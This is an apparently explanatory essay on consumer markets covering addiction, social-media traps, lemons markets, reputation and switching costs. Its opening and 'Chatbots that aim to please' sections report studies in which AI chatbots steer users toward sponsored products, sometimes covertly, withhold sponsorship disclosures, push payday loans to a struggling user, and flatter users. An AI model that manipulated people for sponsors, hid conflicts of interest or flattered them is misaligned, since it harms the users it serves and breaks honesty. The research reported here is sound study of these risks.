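*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far a chatbot can steer people who still make the final choice themselves. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better than the others on average.

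| How the seller promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

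Putting sponsored books first made little difference compared with random choice, which would have led about 20% of people to choose one. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a very large effect. Warning people beforehand and labeling each promoted book "Sponsored" lowered the share who chose one only to 55.5%, and that drop could be due to chance. Without the warning and labels, 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias.

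The chatbots rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books, described them at greater length and added caveats to the others. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about its rivals or described them flatly. Since the chatbots picked their own tactics, this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices. But playing down the rivals resembles the advertisement that made the runner ashamed of his old trainers, because both make the alternative less appealing.

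Whether the steering did harm is less clear. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. When Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. If the chatbots had talked people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the money.

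Still, the test was crude. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, yet most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, so many of them probably didn't care much which book they got. People with weak preferences are easy to steer and lose little by it. The participants also spent none of their own money and had to value books they hadn't read. A chatbot might be less able to change which car somebody buys, but a bad choice would cost the buyer far more.

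The experiment also didn't compare the chatbots with a human bookseller. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites an analysis of 121 randomised trials and another of eight studies, both of which found AI models about as persuasive as people, so a keen shop assistant might have done as well as the chatbots. But customers usually know who pays a shop assistant, and a shop assistant can't serve millions of people at once.

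### Steering without an order to persuade

Salvi and colleagues told the chatbots to persuade. Wu and colleagues tried a gentler instruction on 23 AI models. Each model played a travel website's booking assistant, with instructions that encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. When the sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the alternative, 18 of the 23 models still recommended it more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

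In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the models often suggested a sponsored one instead. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, but on average the models failed to say that the suggestion was sponsored about 65% of the time. That figure is uncertain because Maier and colleagues found that such rates vary widely depending on which AI model grades the answers.

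A sponsor could also benefit from the questions a chatbot asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, ran a small test with simulated shoppers. One AI model asked each shopper a question, and another recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and not its rival's, the second model's recommendations of the sponsored product rose from 40% to 70%, even though every shopper answered truthfully. Telling the first model only that the platform would profit from a sale changed nothing, so a commercial interest doesn't always lead to steering.

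### Asking for a table

Customers can sometimes undo the steering. Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user asked for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. Instructions from the website helped less. Telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest reduced its rate from 45% to 26%.

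The request works partly because it gives the chatbot a rule that leaves little to its judgement. Price can settle the choice between two similar flights, but no listed figure shows which novel someone will enjoy. Customers also have to know to ask, and those who do are probably the same people who check the price of ink before they buy a printer.

Maier and colleagues tried the table only on flights. In a separate test, they told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, to a user who described money troubles. The OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. A neutral table might help that user find the cheapest payday loan, but it wouldn't show whether she would be better off without one.

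## Addictive products and products people wish did not exist

Like payday loans, cigarettes are a product that some customers would be better off without. Many smokers say they wish they didn't buy them, even though they know the price and have read the warning on the packet. Economists disagree about whether to believe these smokers.

### Addicts who plan ahead

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their theory, a smoker weighs the pleasure of a cigarette against its full price, which is what he pays in the shop plus the value of the later harm, including damage to his health and stronger cravings. If a cigarette costs $1 and does harm worth $6 later, its full price is $7, and he smokes it only if the pleasure is worth more than that to him.

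By their definition, a person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads him to consume more later. The link is a stock of past consumption, which grows with use and fades with time. A simple version is:

next day's stock = (1 − d) × (today's stock + today's consumption)

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each day. If d is a half, someone who starts smoking ten cigarettes a day has a stock of 5 on the second day and 7.5 on the third, and after that it climbs towards 10. As the stock grows, they enjoy life less but want the next cigarette more.

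The theory can explain some behaviour that looks irrational. Because smoking today and smoking tomorrow reinforce each other, a strong addict may find it hard to settle at a moderate level, so if he quits, he does so abruptly. A soldier who takes heroin under the stress of war may build up enough of a habit to continue at home. Becker and Murphy accepted that many addicts are miserable, but thought they would be even more miserable without the drug. Becker and Murphy compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act when the benefits sufficiently exceed the costs.

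If this is right, cigarette sales are no more of a problem for consumer sovereignty than bread sales, and governments should tax smoking only for the harm it does to other people.

The theory also predicts that smokers will cut down when they learn that cigarettes are about to become more expensive, because the habit will cost more to keep up. Gruber and Köszegi tested this in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), using American birth records from 1989 to 1996 that included how much new mothers smoked. The mothers smoked less after their state had passed a tobacco tax but before the tax took effect and the price went up. So these smokers did look ahead, but someone can look ahead and still give the future too little weight.

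### Refusing tomorrow, buying today

Gruber and Köszegi kept most of the older theory and added present bias. A consistent planner adds up her wellbeing, U, over time like this:

U₀ + δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …

A person with present bias multiplies everything after today by an extra weight, β, which is less than 1:

U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

She changes her mind as time passes because of the extra weight she puts on the present, not because of the ordinary discount δ, which reduces the value of the future at a constant rate. Gruber and Köszegi believed that experiments with small rewards implied a β of at least 0.7 over a week.

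Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and a product gives pleasure worth 10 now and harm worth 12 later. Today the harm feels like 8.4, so the buyer will pay up to 1.6. The day before, the pleasure would have felt like only 7 and the harm like 8.4, so she would have refused the product even for free, like the smoker who plans not to smoke. At a price of 1, each purchase leaves her 3 worse off, since she gets 10, suffers 12 and pays 1.

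Competition can then harm some buyers, whereas a lower price for bread benefits everyone who buys it. If a rival cuts the price to 0.5, she saves 0.5 on each purchase. But another customer, who gets pleasure worth only 9.2, would pay at most 0.8. He didn't buy the product at a price of 1, but he buys it at 0.5 and ends up 3.3 worse off.

Smokers' attempts to quit bear on which theory describes them better. Gruber and Köszegi cite figures from the early 1990s showing that eight in ten American smokers wanted to quit, that the average smoker tried to every eight and a half months, and that 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy had argued that someone who doesn't know which method will work for him has to experiment, and will often fail. Gruber and Köszegi found it implausible that smokers would learn so slowly.

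Teenagers' forecasts are harder for the older theory to explain. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who had expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who had expected to continue, so their expectations did not predict whether they would quit. This could reflect overconfidence rather than present bias, but it is evidence against the idea that smokers carry out a consistent plan.

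In one study, some smokers punished themselves by tearing up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. A person who stuck to his plans would have no reason to do this, because he could smoke less without the penalty.

Gruber and Köszegi estimated that a pack of cigarettes does about $30 of harm to the smoker, roughly a hundred times the estimated harm to others. They concluded that even modest present bias would justify a tax at least a dollar a pack higher than the older theory recommends. The extra tax is much smaller than the harm because smokers already take most of the harm into account.

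### Depending on heavy users

A firm that sells to people with weak self-control may come to depend on them. Bhattacharya, Angus and colleagues (2018) estimated in *How Dependent Is the Alcohol Industry on Heavy Drinking in England?* that the 4% of people who drank at harmful levels provided 23% of alcohol revenue. A House of Lords committee reported in *Gambling Harm* (2020) that British gambling companies made 60% of their profits from the 5% of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so. Heavy use isn't always a mistake, since keen readers also buy most of the books. But a bookmaker that helped all its problem gamblers stop would lose much of its income.

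The US Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting in 2018, and researchers have since compared households in states that did so at different times. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2024) found that people paid for their bets by investing less, not by cutting back on other gambling, and that households already short of money built up more credit card debt. *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling* (Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio, 2024) found that bankruptcies rose and lenders sent more debts to collectors, particularly where people could bet online. Somebody who saves less because he enjoys betting may know what he is doing, but that is much harder to believe of somebody who goes bankrupt.

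### Paying people to put down their phones

Social media platforms usually charge nothing, so users mainly give up time to use them. The economist Hunt Allcott and others paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They reported in a 2020 paper that an overall index of the users' wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement.

A later experiment tried to find out how much use comes from poor self-control. For *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. For three weeks, the researchers paid each member of a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of social media, browsers and YouTube. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used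 these apps 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

Another randomly chosen group could set daily time limits that took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. Like the smokers who tore up dollar bills, they were willing to give up money to restrict themselves. On average, they would pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

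Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. The estimated excess use was under ten minutes a day for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%. The 31% estimate depends on the model, and the pandemic had just begun when the study took place, but the finding that people use limits when they get them doesn't depend on the model. The researchers guided people through setting the limits, and think that just offering the tool would have had less effect.

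People can use a product too much and still be glad to have it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year in total, but they also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. About 42% of the participants in their study didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and only 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

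### Paying to get rid of TikTok

Those estimates of consumer surplus have a problem, though, because researchers usually ask how much a person would have to be paid to give up a platform while everybody else stays on it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 American college students that question and then a different one.

TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and Instagram users wanted $47. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would later draw a sum at random and offer it to a student only if it was at least as much as she had asked for. A student who asked for more than she needed could therefore miss an offer she would have liked.

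The researchers then asked what each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participating students at her university to deactivate, including herself. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 for this, and Instagram users $6. Among TikTok users, 60% would pay something, as would 83% of the students who didn't use TikTok.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference with two measures of a product's value:

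value of using it = wellbeing as a user − wellbeing if she alone stays off

value of its existence = wellbeing as a user − wellbeing if nobody uses it

The two measures are equal for a loaf of bread, because a customer who doesn't buy one is no worse off when her neighbours do. For TikTok, the first measure is $55 and the second is −$24, so being the only person without it must be $79 worse than nobody having it.

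| | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses it | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$24 | −$6 |
| Everybody uses it except her | −$79 | −$53 |

Once the others have joined, each student is right to join too, but students would be better off on average if nobody had. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can begin with a few people who like the product. As more people join, staying off gets lonelier, until people who never wanted the product join too. This can happen even when everyone has self-control and is well informed, so a tool that limits screen time won't solve the problem. Heavy use therefore doesn't show that a product benefits its users.

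The trap also gives firms a reason to make life worse for people who don't buy. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), a fuller account of the experiment, gives the example of iPhones, which show messages from Android phones in green instead of blue. The colour doesn't make an iPhone better, but it may embarrass a teenager who doesn't have one.

To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of those apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them, which is good evidence that the method doesn't produce negative values by itself. The sample is a weaker point, because only about half of the students who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and people who are happy to give up TikTok for a month may be unusual.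 The results also depended on how the researchers measured preferences. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month's break on campus. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% against 46%. It seems well established that many students are in a trap, but the size of the trap is still uncertain.

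### Chatbots that aim to please

The makers of AI chatbots can run into a similar problem when they train a model on what users approve of. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the update was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead.

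Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested flattery in experiments with more than 1,600 people. Some discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A company that judged its chatbot by ratings and repeat visits would have chosen the flattering one.

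It is less clear that chatbots are addictive. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, and loneliness may have led people to use it more.

OpenAI withdrew the flattering model, partly because users complained in public. The flattery was easy to notice, and a subtler version might have stayed in use.

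### Social media in court

American courts have begun to consider whether companies are liable for addictive design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman's mental health, in the first of thousands of such cases to reach trial. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, of which Meta owed $2.1 million. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026).

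In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported, and by 10 July Meta had appealed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records that a second test case ended before reaching a jury. YouTube settled in June, and the plaintiff dropped the suit in July after settling with every defendant except Meta. State governments are also suing Meta, and their trial was due to start in August. Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* called it a potential trillion-dollar case.

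Six million dollars is a trivial sum for Meta, but a thousand similar verdicts would cost $6 billion. Damages on that scale could make a design that keeps people scrolling less profitable than one they would have chosen in advance. But the two are hard to tell apart. Allcott and colleagues would call a feature addictive if users, choosing ahead of time, would rather not have it, and merely engaging if they would sign up for more. Both kinds of feature keep people on the app for longer, so a company's usage figures can't show which kind it has built.

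### When help pays

Some firms sell ways to quit a product, and the buyer in the earlier example shows why. The day before, she expects the purchase to leave her 3 worse off, but she discounts this to 2.1 because it is in the future. She would therefore pay up to 2.1 for a lock that stops her buying. The product's seller makes at most 1 from her, so the lock's seller could earn more.

The lock seller faces two problems. First, the buyer may underestimate her risk of giving in. If she thinks the chance is only one in five, she will pay only 0.42 for the lock. Participants in the phone experiment made a similar mistake, consistently underestimating how much they would use their apps. Second, somebody may sell a key. When tomorrow comes, the product is worth 1.6 to her and costs 1, so she would pay up to 0.6 to get around the lock. Gruber and Köszegi expected markets to undermine self-control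 products in this way. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would sell a drug to stop the pain.

A limit on app use that people can override works better if overriding it takes time. Apps such as One Sec and ScreenZen make people wait briefly before opening a distracting app, and the temptation may pass while they wait. Apple's and Google's built-in limits mostly let users override them immediately.

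A platform could gain from selling the limits itself if it earned little enough from users' attention. In the phone experiment, the limits were worth $4.20 to the average user over three weeks and cut use by about 7.7 hours. A platform that could charge the full $4.20 would gain from selling them if it earned less than about 55 cents per hour of use. If it earned more, it would do better to hide the limits in a settings menu, where Allcott and colleagues say most platforms now keep them.

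Competition favours firms that help people resist a habit when customers know they have a problem, pay for help before the temptation arrives and can't easily back out. It also matters that these firms don't make money from the habit.

None of this frees anyone from a collective trap, because a student who buys a lock for TikTok is still left out unless the others leave too. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th asks parents to promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a smartphone.

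## Whether buyers can reward honest quality

Smokers and TikTok users mostly know what they are getting, but used-car buyers often don't, though the seller usually does. Buyers who can't tell good quality from bad won't pay extra for good quality, so sellers who provide it may lose money even if customers badly want it.

### Why good cars leave the market

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that this problem can destroy a market. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from £0 to £2,000, and buyers value each car 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to be sold. But only the owners know which cars are good, so all the cars have to sell at the same price.

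At a price of £2,000, every owner would sell, but the average car would be worth only £1,500 to a buyer, so nobody would pay £2,000. At £1,500, the owners of the best quarter of cars would keep them, and the average car still on sale would be worth only £1,125 to a buyer. Whatever the price, the average car on offer is worth three quarters of it to a buyer, so nobody buys one.

Trade is difficult because the owners know more about their cars than the buyers do. If they knew no more than the buyers, an owner would expect his car to be worth £1,000 to him and £1,500 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit them both.

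Nobody in this example is cheated, because nobody buys. Akerlof thought dishonesty did most of its harm this way, by preventing honest business. He applied the same reasoning to medical insurance for people over 65. As the price rises, the healthiest customers drop out, so there may be no price that covers the insurer's costs, even if everyone would pay the expected cost of their own care. He considered this a major argument for Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people.

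Used cars do sell, and Akerlof chose them because they were easy to understand, not because the model was realistic. He listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences among the things that keep such markets going.

### Before, after or never

How well these remedies work depends on when the buyer discovers the quality. She can judge a sweater's colour in the shop, which makes the sweater a search good. Bread is what the economist Phillip Nelson called an experience good, because she has to eat a loaf to know how it tastes. She may never be able to judge some other things. A driver whose car works again can't tell whether the mechanic replaced a part that was fine. Economists call such repairs credence goods, because the customer has to take the quality on trust.

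### What honesty costs

A customer who discovers bad quality after buying can refuse to buy again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that threat is enough to keep a firm honest. They assumed that no court enforces the firm's promises, that its managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that once it cheats one customer, all of them hear about it.

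Suppose a good kettle costs £10 to make, a bad one that looks identical costs £6, and interest is 10% a year. A firm that sells good kettles for £10 earns nothing from them, so it loses nothing by switching to bad ones and making £4 on each. If the price is £10.40, an honest firm earns 40p a kettle every year. A firm that cheats for a year gains an extra £4 a kettle but then loses that 40p a year forever. Since £4 in the bank also earns 40p a year, the gain and the loss are equal, and at any higher price the firm earns more by staying honest.

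The firm needs a bigger premium if customers take longer to find out:

required premium = cost saving × ((1 + r)^T − 1)

Here r is the interest rate and T is the number of years a firm can cheat before customers notice. A firm that cheats collects the premium and the £4 saving for T years, then nothing. At the required premium, cheating is worth as much as staying honest and collecting only the premium forever.

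| Years before customers notice | Premium | Price of an honest kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.40 | £10.40 |
| 2 | £0.84 | £10.84 |
| 5 | £2.44 | £12.44 |
| 10 | £6.37 | £16.37 |

Slow detection can remove a good product from the market even though people would pay what it costs to make. Suppose a bad kettle sells for £6 and a customer values a good one at £6 more than the bad one. At £10.40 she buys the good one. At £12.44 the good one costs her £6.44 more than the bad one, so she buys the bad one, although the good one costs only £4 more to make.

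The premium gives firms a reason to be honest, although Lerner's measure would treat it as market power. If rivals pushed the price down to £10, customers would pay less, but no firm would have any reason to be honest. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers understand this and don't believe that a kettle costing less than £10.40 can be good, so new firms attracted by the profit can't undercut the old ones. Instead they spend money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a shop sign, a carpet cut to fit the shop or an advertising campaign.

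A firm that sells 1,000 kettles a year earns £400 a year in premiums, which is worth £4,000 at 10% interest, so competition leads it to spend about £4,000 on its brand name. It would gain the same amount by cheating for a year. An expensive advertisement can therefore reassure buyers even if it contains no facts about kettles, because it shows that the firm has something to lose. The same reasoning might justify paying extra for Bayer aspirin, though pharmacists rarely seem to think the reassurance is worth the money.

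The premium keeps a seller honest only if the seller expects to be around to collect it. If a kettle maker has a one in five chance of closing each year for unrelated reasons, the premium it needs rises from 40p to £1.50, even if customers notice cheating within a year. If everyone knows the date on which it will close, no premium is high enough. It will cheat in its last year, so customers won't pay for quality that year. It then has nothing to lose by cheating in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

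Klein and Leffler also assumed that a cheat can't come back under a new name. If he can, and customers trust the new name just as much, a higher premium is useless because the cheat collects it too.

### Whether a good name pays

On eBay, sellers can register again under a new name, and buyers usually pay before they see the goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) tested how much a good record is worth there. They worked with a dealer in vintage postcards who had more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. Over twelve weeks he sold 198 matched pairs of lots, with one lot in each pair randomly assigned to his own name and the other to one of seven new names. He gave every buyer the same service.

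Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more to the established name, which sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new ones. The price difference was only just statistically significant, but it is what the theory predicts. Buyers have to treat newcomers with some suspicion, or cheats could start again under a new name without penalty. This suspicion also lowers the prices honest newcomers can get.

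Resnick and colleagues then bought a few lots from some of the new seller names and left one or two complaints that the goods were not as described. To their surprise, they found no effect on what later buyers would pay, but the test used only 35 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed real eBay sellers and found a much larger penalty. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Further complaints arrived faster but did much less damage. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because a seller whose service is getting worse could lose customers even without a bad rating. Sellers also received more complaints than usual just before they left eBay. The complaints may have driven them out, or they may have already decided to leave and stopped trying,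 as Klein and Leffler would expect.

Restaurant reviews offer a cleaner test, because the website Yelp rounds each restaurant's average rating before displaying it. Two restaurants with almost the same average can therefore show different numbers of stars. Michael Luca compared such restaurants in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) and found that an extra star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, not chains, presumably because people already know what to expect from a chain.

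Akerlof noticed that American chain restaurants mostly stand beside highways, where few customers are local and a familiar name is most useful. But whoever runs a branch there has little reason to protect the name, since a traveller who gets a bad burger will blame the whole chain. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that belonging to a chain encourages cleanliness, but that franchised branches tend to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. Klein and Leffler describe one remedy, in which the chain leases the land to the franchisee, who loses whatever he spent on the building if the chain drops him.

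### Grades in restaurant windows

Diners can't usually see the kitchen, and someone who falls ill may not know which meal caused it. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. In January 1998, county inspectors began giving each restaurant they visited a card with a hygiene grade to put in its window. By the end of that year, most cities in the county required restaurants to display the card.

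Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results and tax records from before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but when customers couldn't see the scores, cleaner restaurants took in no more money than dirty ones. After the cards went up, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

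Restaurant inspection scores might have risen because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient. Jin and Leslie argued that kitchens were cleaner, since hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators often cited the 20% figure in support.

The claim that restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions turned out to be wrong. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) used many more years of hospital records and found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak before the cards arrived. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. The paper did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue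 figures are still good evidence that customers reward cleanliness when they can see it. But without the fall in admissions, it is much harder to rule out that inspection scores rose because inspectors became more lenient, so nobody knows whether the cards made the food safer.

### Bought praise and generous raters

Online ratings are less independent than restaurant health inspections because they come from customers, whom sellers can pay for praise. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked products whose sellers recruited reviewers in large private Facebook groups. The sellers paid people to buy a product on Amazon and praise it. They did this for many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and many reviews.

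The bought reviews raised a product's average rating significantly, but only for a short time. A temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers separate the effect of ratings from other reasons a product might sell well, and they found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

Even a short-lived boost helps a seller who doesn't plan to stay. The honest kettle firm earns £400 a year, while a cheat with the same sales earns £4,400. If the cheat can make a new name look trustworthy each year with £2,000 of bought reviews, he clears £2,400 a year without ever making a good kettle.

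AI models can now write convincing reviews for almost nothing. That probably matters most on websites where anyone can post a review. In the Facebook groups, reviewers had to buy the product, and using AI to write the review doesn't remove that expense. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned businesses from buying or selling fake reviews, including those written by AI, and the commission can seek fines from companies that knowingly break it. Fines deter sellers less when they can disappear, so much depends on how well websites check who is selling and who is reviewing.

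Honest reviewers can also make ratings less useful by lowering their standards. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that average ratings had risen over time in five online marketplaces. An earlier version, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the rise in one marketplace to lower standards and some of the rest to happier customers.

Buyers seem to inflate ratings out of kindness. If most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating hurts, so a fairly satisfied customer gives five, which makes four look even worse for the next seller. Customers on one marketplace were candid when it collected feedback privately, but those ratings began to inflate too after it made them public. Ratings are useful only if low ones can hurt bad sellers, but that is also why people hesitate to give low ones.

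### When the buyer never finds out

Reviews are least helpful for credence goods, because the reviewers don't know what they got either. The economists Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter studied this problem in 2011 by having people trade in a laboratory market. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses the same kind of market to test AI agents, and sets out how it should work if everyone is selfish.

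Each customer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and solving it is worth 10 to her. Only the expert knows which kind it is. A big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a small one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A customer who doesn't go to an expert gets 1.6. Four experts compete on price, and prices must be whole numbers.

With no rules, the expert always gives the small treatment and charges for the big one. Customers expect this, so they know they have only an even chance of a cure. That chance is worth 5 to them on average, so they will pay no more than 3.

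| Rule | Price of treatment | Customer's average gain | Expert's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, whatever he does | 2 | 1 |
| Customer can see which treatment she got | 3 for small, 7 for big | 5 | 1 |
| Expert must solve the problem | 5, whatever he does | 5 | 1 |

Under the second rule, an expert who charges 3 and 7 makes a profit of 1 on either treatment, so he gains nothing by giving the wrong one. If he charged 8 for the big treatment, customers would expect him to recommend it to everybody, and they would go to a rival. Under the third rule, he still lies about what he did, but customers know he will, and competition keeps the price down to 5.

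People in experiments did not follow the theory closely. Requiring experts to solve the customer's problem helped a great deal, but letting customers see the treatment helped much less than predicted. Seeing the treatment helps only if customers compare the expert's profit on each treatment, and most people just look at the price. Erlei and Meub note that people in such experiments often cooperate moderately even without any rules, because some experts care about their customers.

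The rule that helped most in the laboratory is often hard to enforce outside it. A driver can show a court that her car still won't start, but she can't easily show that it would have started without the new part.

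## Whether customers can leave

A driver who suspects her mechanic of inventing repairs can easily try another garage, but changing banks means moving every regular payment, and changing software means learning a new program. These switching costs give the existing supplier some power over its customers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, asks whether fierce competition for new customers makes up for weak competition once they have joined.

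### Cheap at first, expensive later

Suppose it costs any broadband company £50 a year to supply a household, and switching companies costs the household £30 in time and trouble. Each household needs two years of broadband. In the second year, a rival offers to supply the household for £50. Including the £30, switching would cost the household £80, so its current company can charge £80 and keep it.

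In the first year, every company can see that a new customer will bring in £30 of profit later. They compete for that profit by cutting the first price until none is left:

first price = 50 − 30 = 20

total = 20 + 80 = 100

Two years of broadband cost £100 to supply, and the household pays £100 in total, so it pays no more than if it could leave freely. This is true even if the household never thinks about the second year, because the companies take that year into account when they set their prices.

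The uneven prices still do some damage. Klemperer points out that if printers are cheap and ink is expensive, people may buy a fancier printer than they need and then print too little.

### When the customer loses

The household does well only if the first price falls to £20. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) explains why it might not. A customer who expects to switch to a better deal soon has little reason to look for the best one now. If she keeps putting off the switch, companies don't need to offer her a bargain at the start. If she pays £50 in the first year and £80 in the second, she pays £130 in total.

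Established companies may also be reluctant to compete for new customers. If a company has to charge everyone the same price, a discount for newcomers reduces what it earns from existing customers. Klemperer calls this reluctance the "fat-cat" effect. It makes it easier for a new company to sell to first-time buyers, but a company that needs to attract its rivals' customers has to compensate each customer for the £30 lost by switching. Most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise profits. Klemperer found some support in laboratory experiments but little convincing evidence from real markets.

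Sometimes the lock-in surprises customers. Kodak tried to stop independent firms from repairing its photocopiers, and Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades wouldn't fit. Someone who bought before such a change may have paid the full £50, with no discount to offset the £80 that came later.

A contract that fixes the second year's price at £50 doesn't fully protect the household either. The company can let its service deteriorate until it is worth £30 less, and the household still won't gain by leaving. If the worse service saves the company only £10, competition lowers the first price by only £10. The household pays £90 and loses £30 of quality, so it is £20 worse off than with good service at £100, and nobody gains that £20.

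Existing customers can also subsidise new ones. Suppose half of households switch companies every year at no cost, while the other half face the £30 cost of switching and stay. If companies can't tell the two groups apart when they sign up, competition leads them to charge new customers £42.50 and existing ones £72.50. Companies make no profit overall, but over two years a household that stays pays £115 and one that switches pays £85.

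| | First year | Second year | Cost to the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is free | £50 | £50 | £100 |
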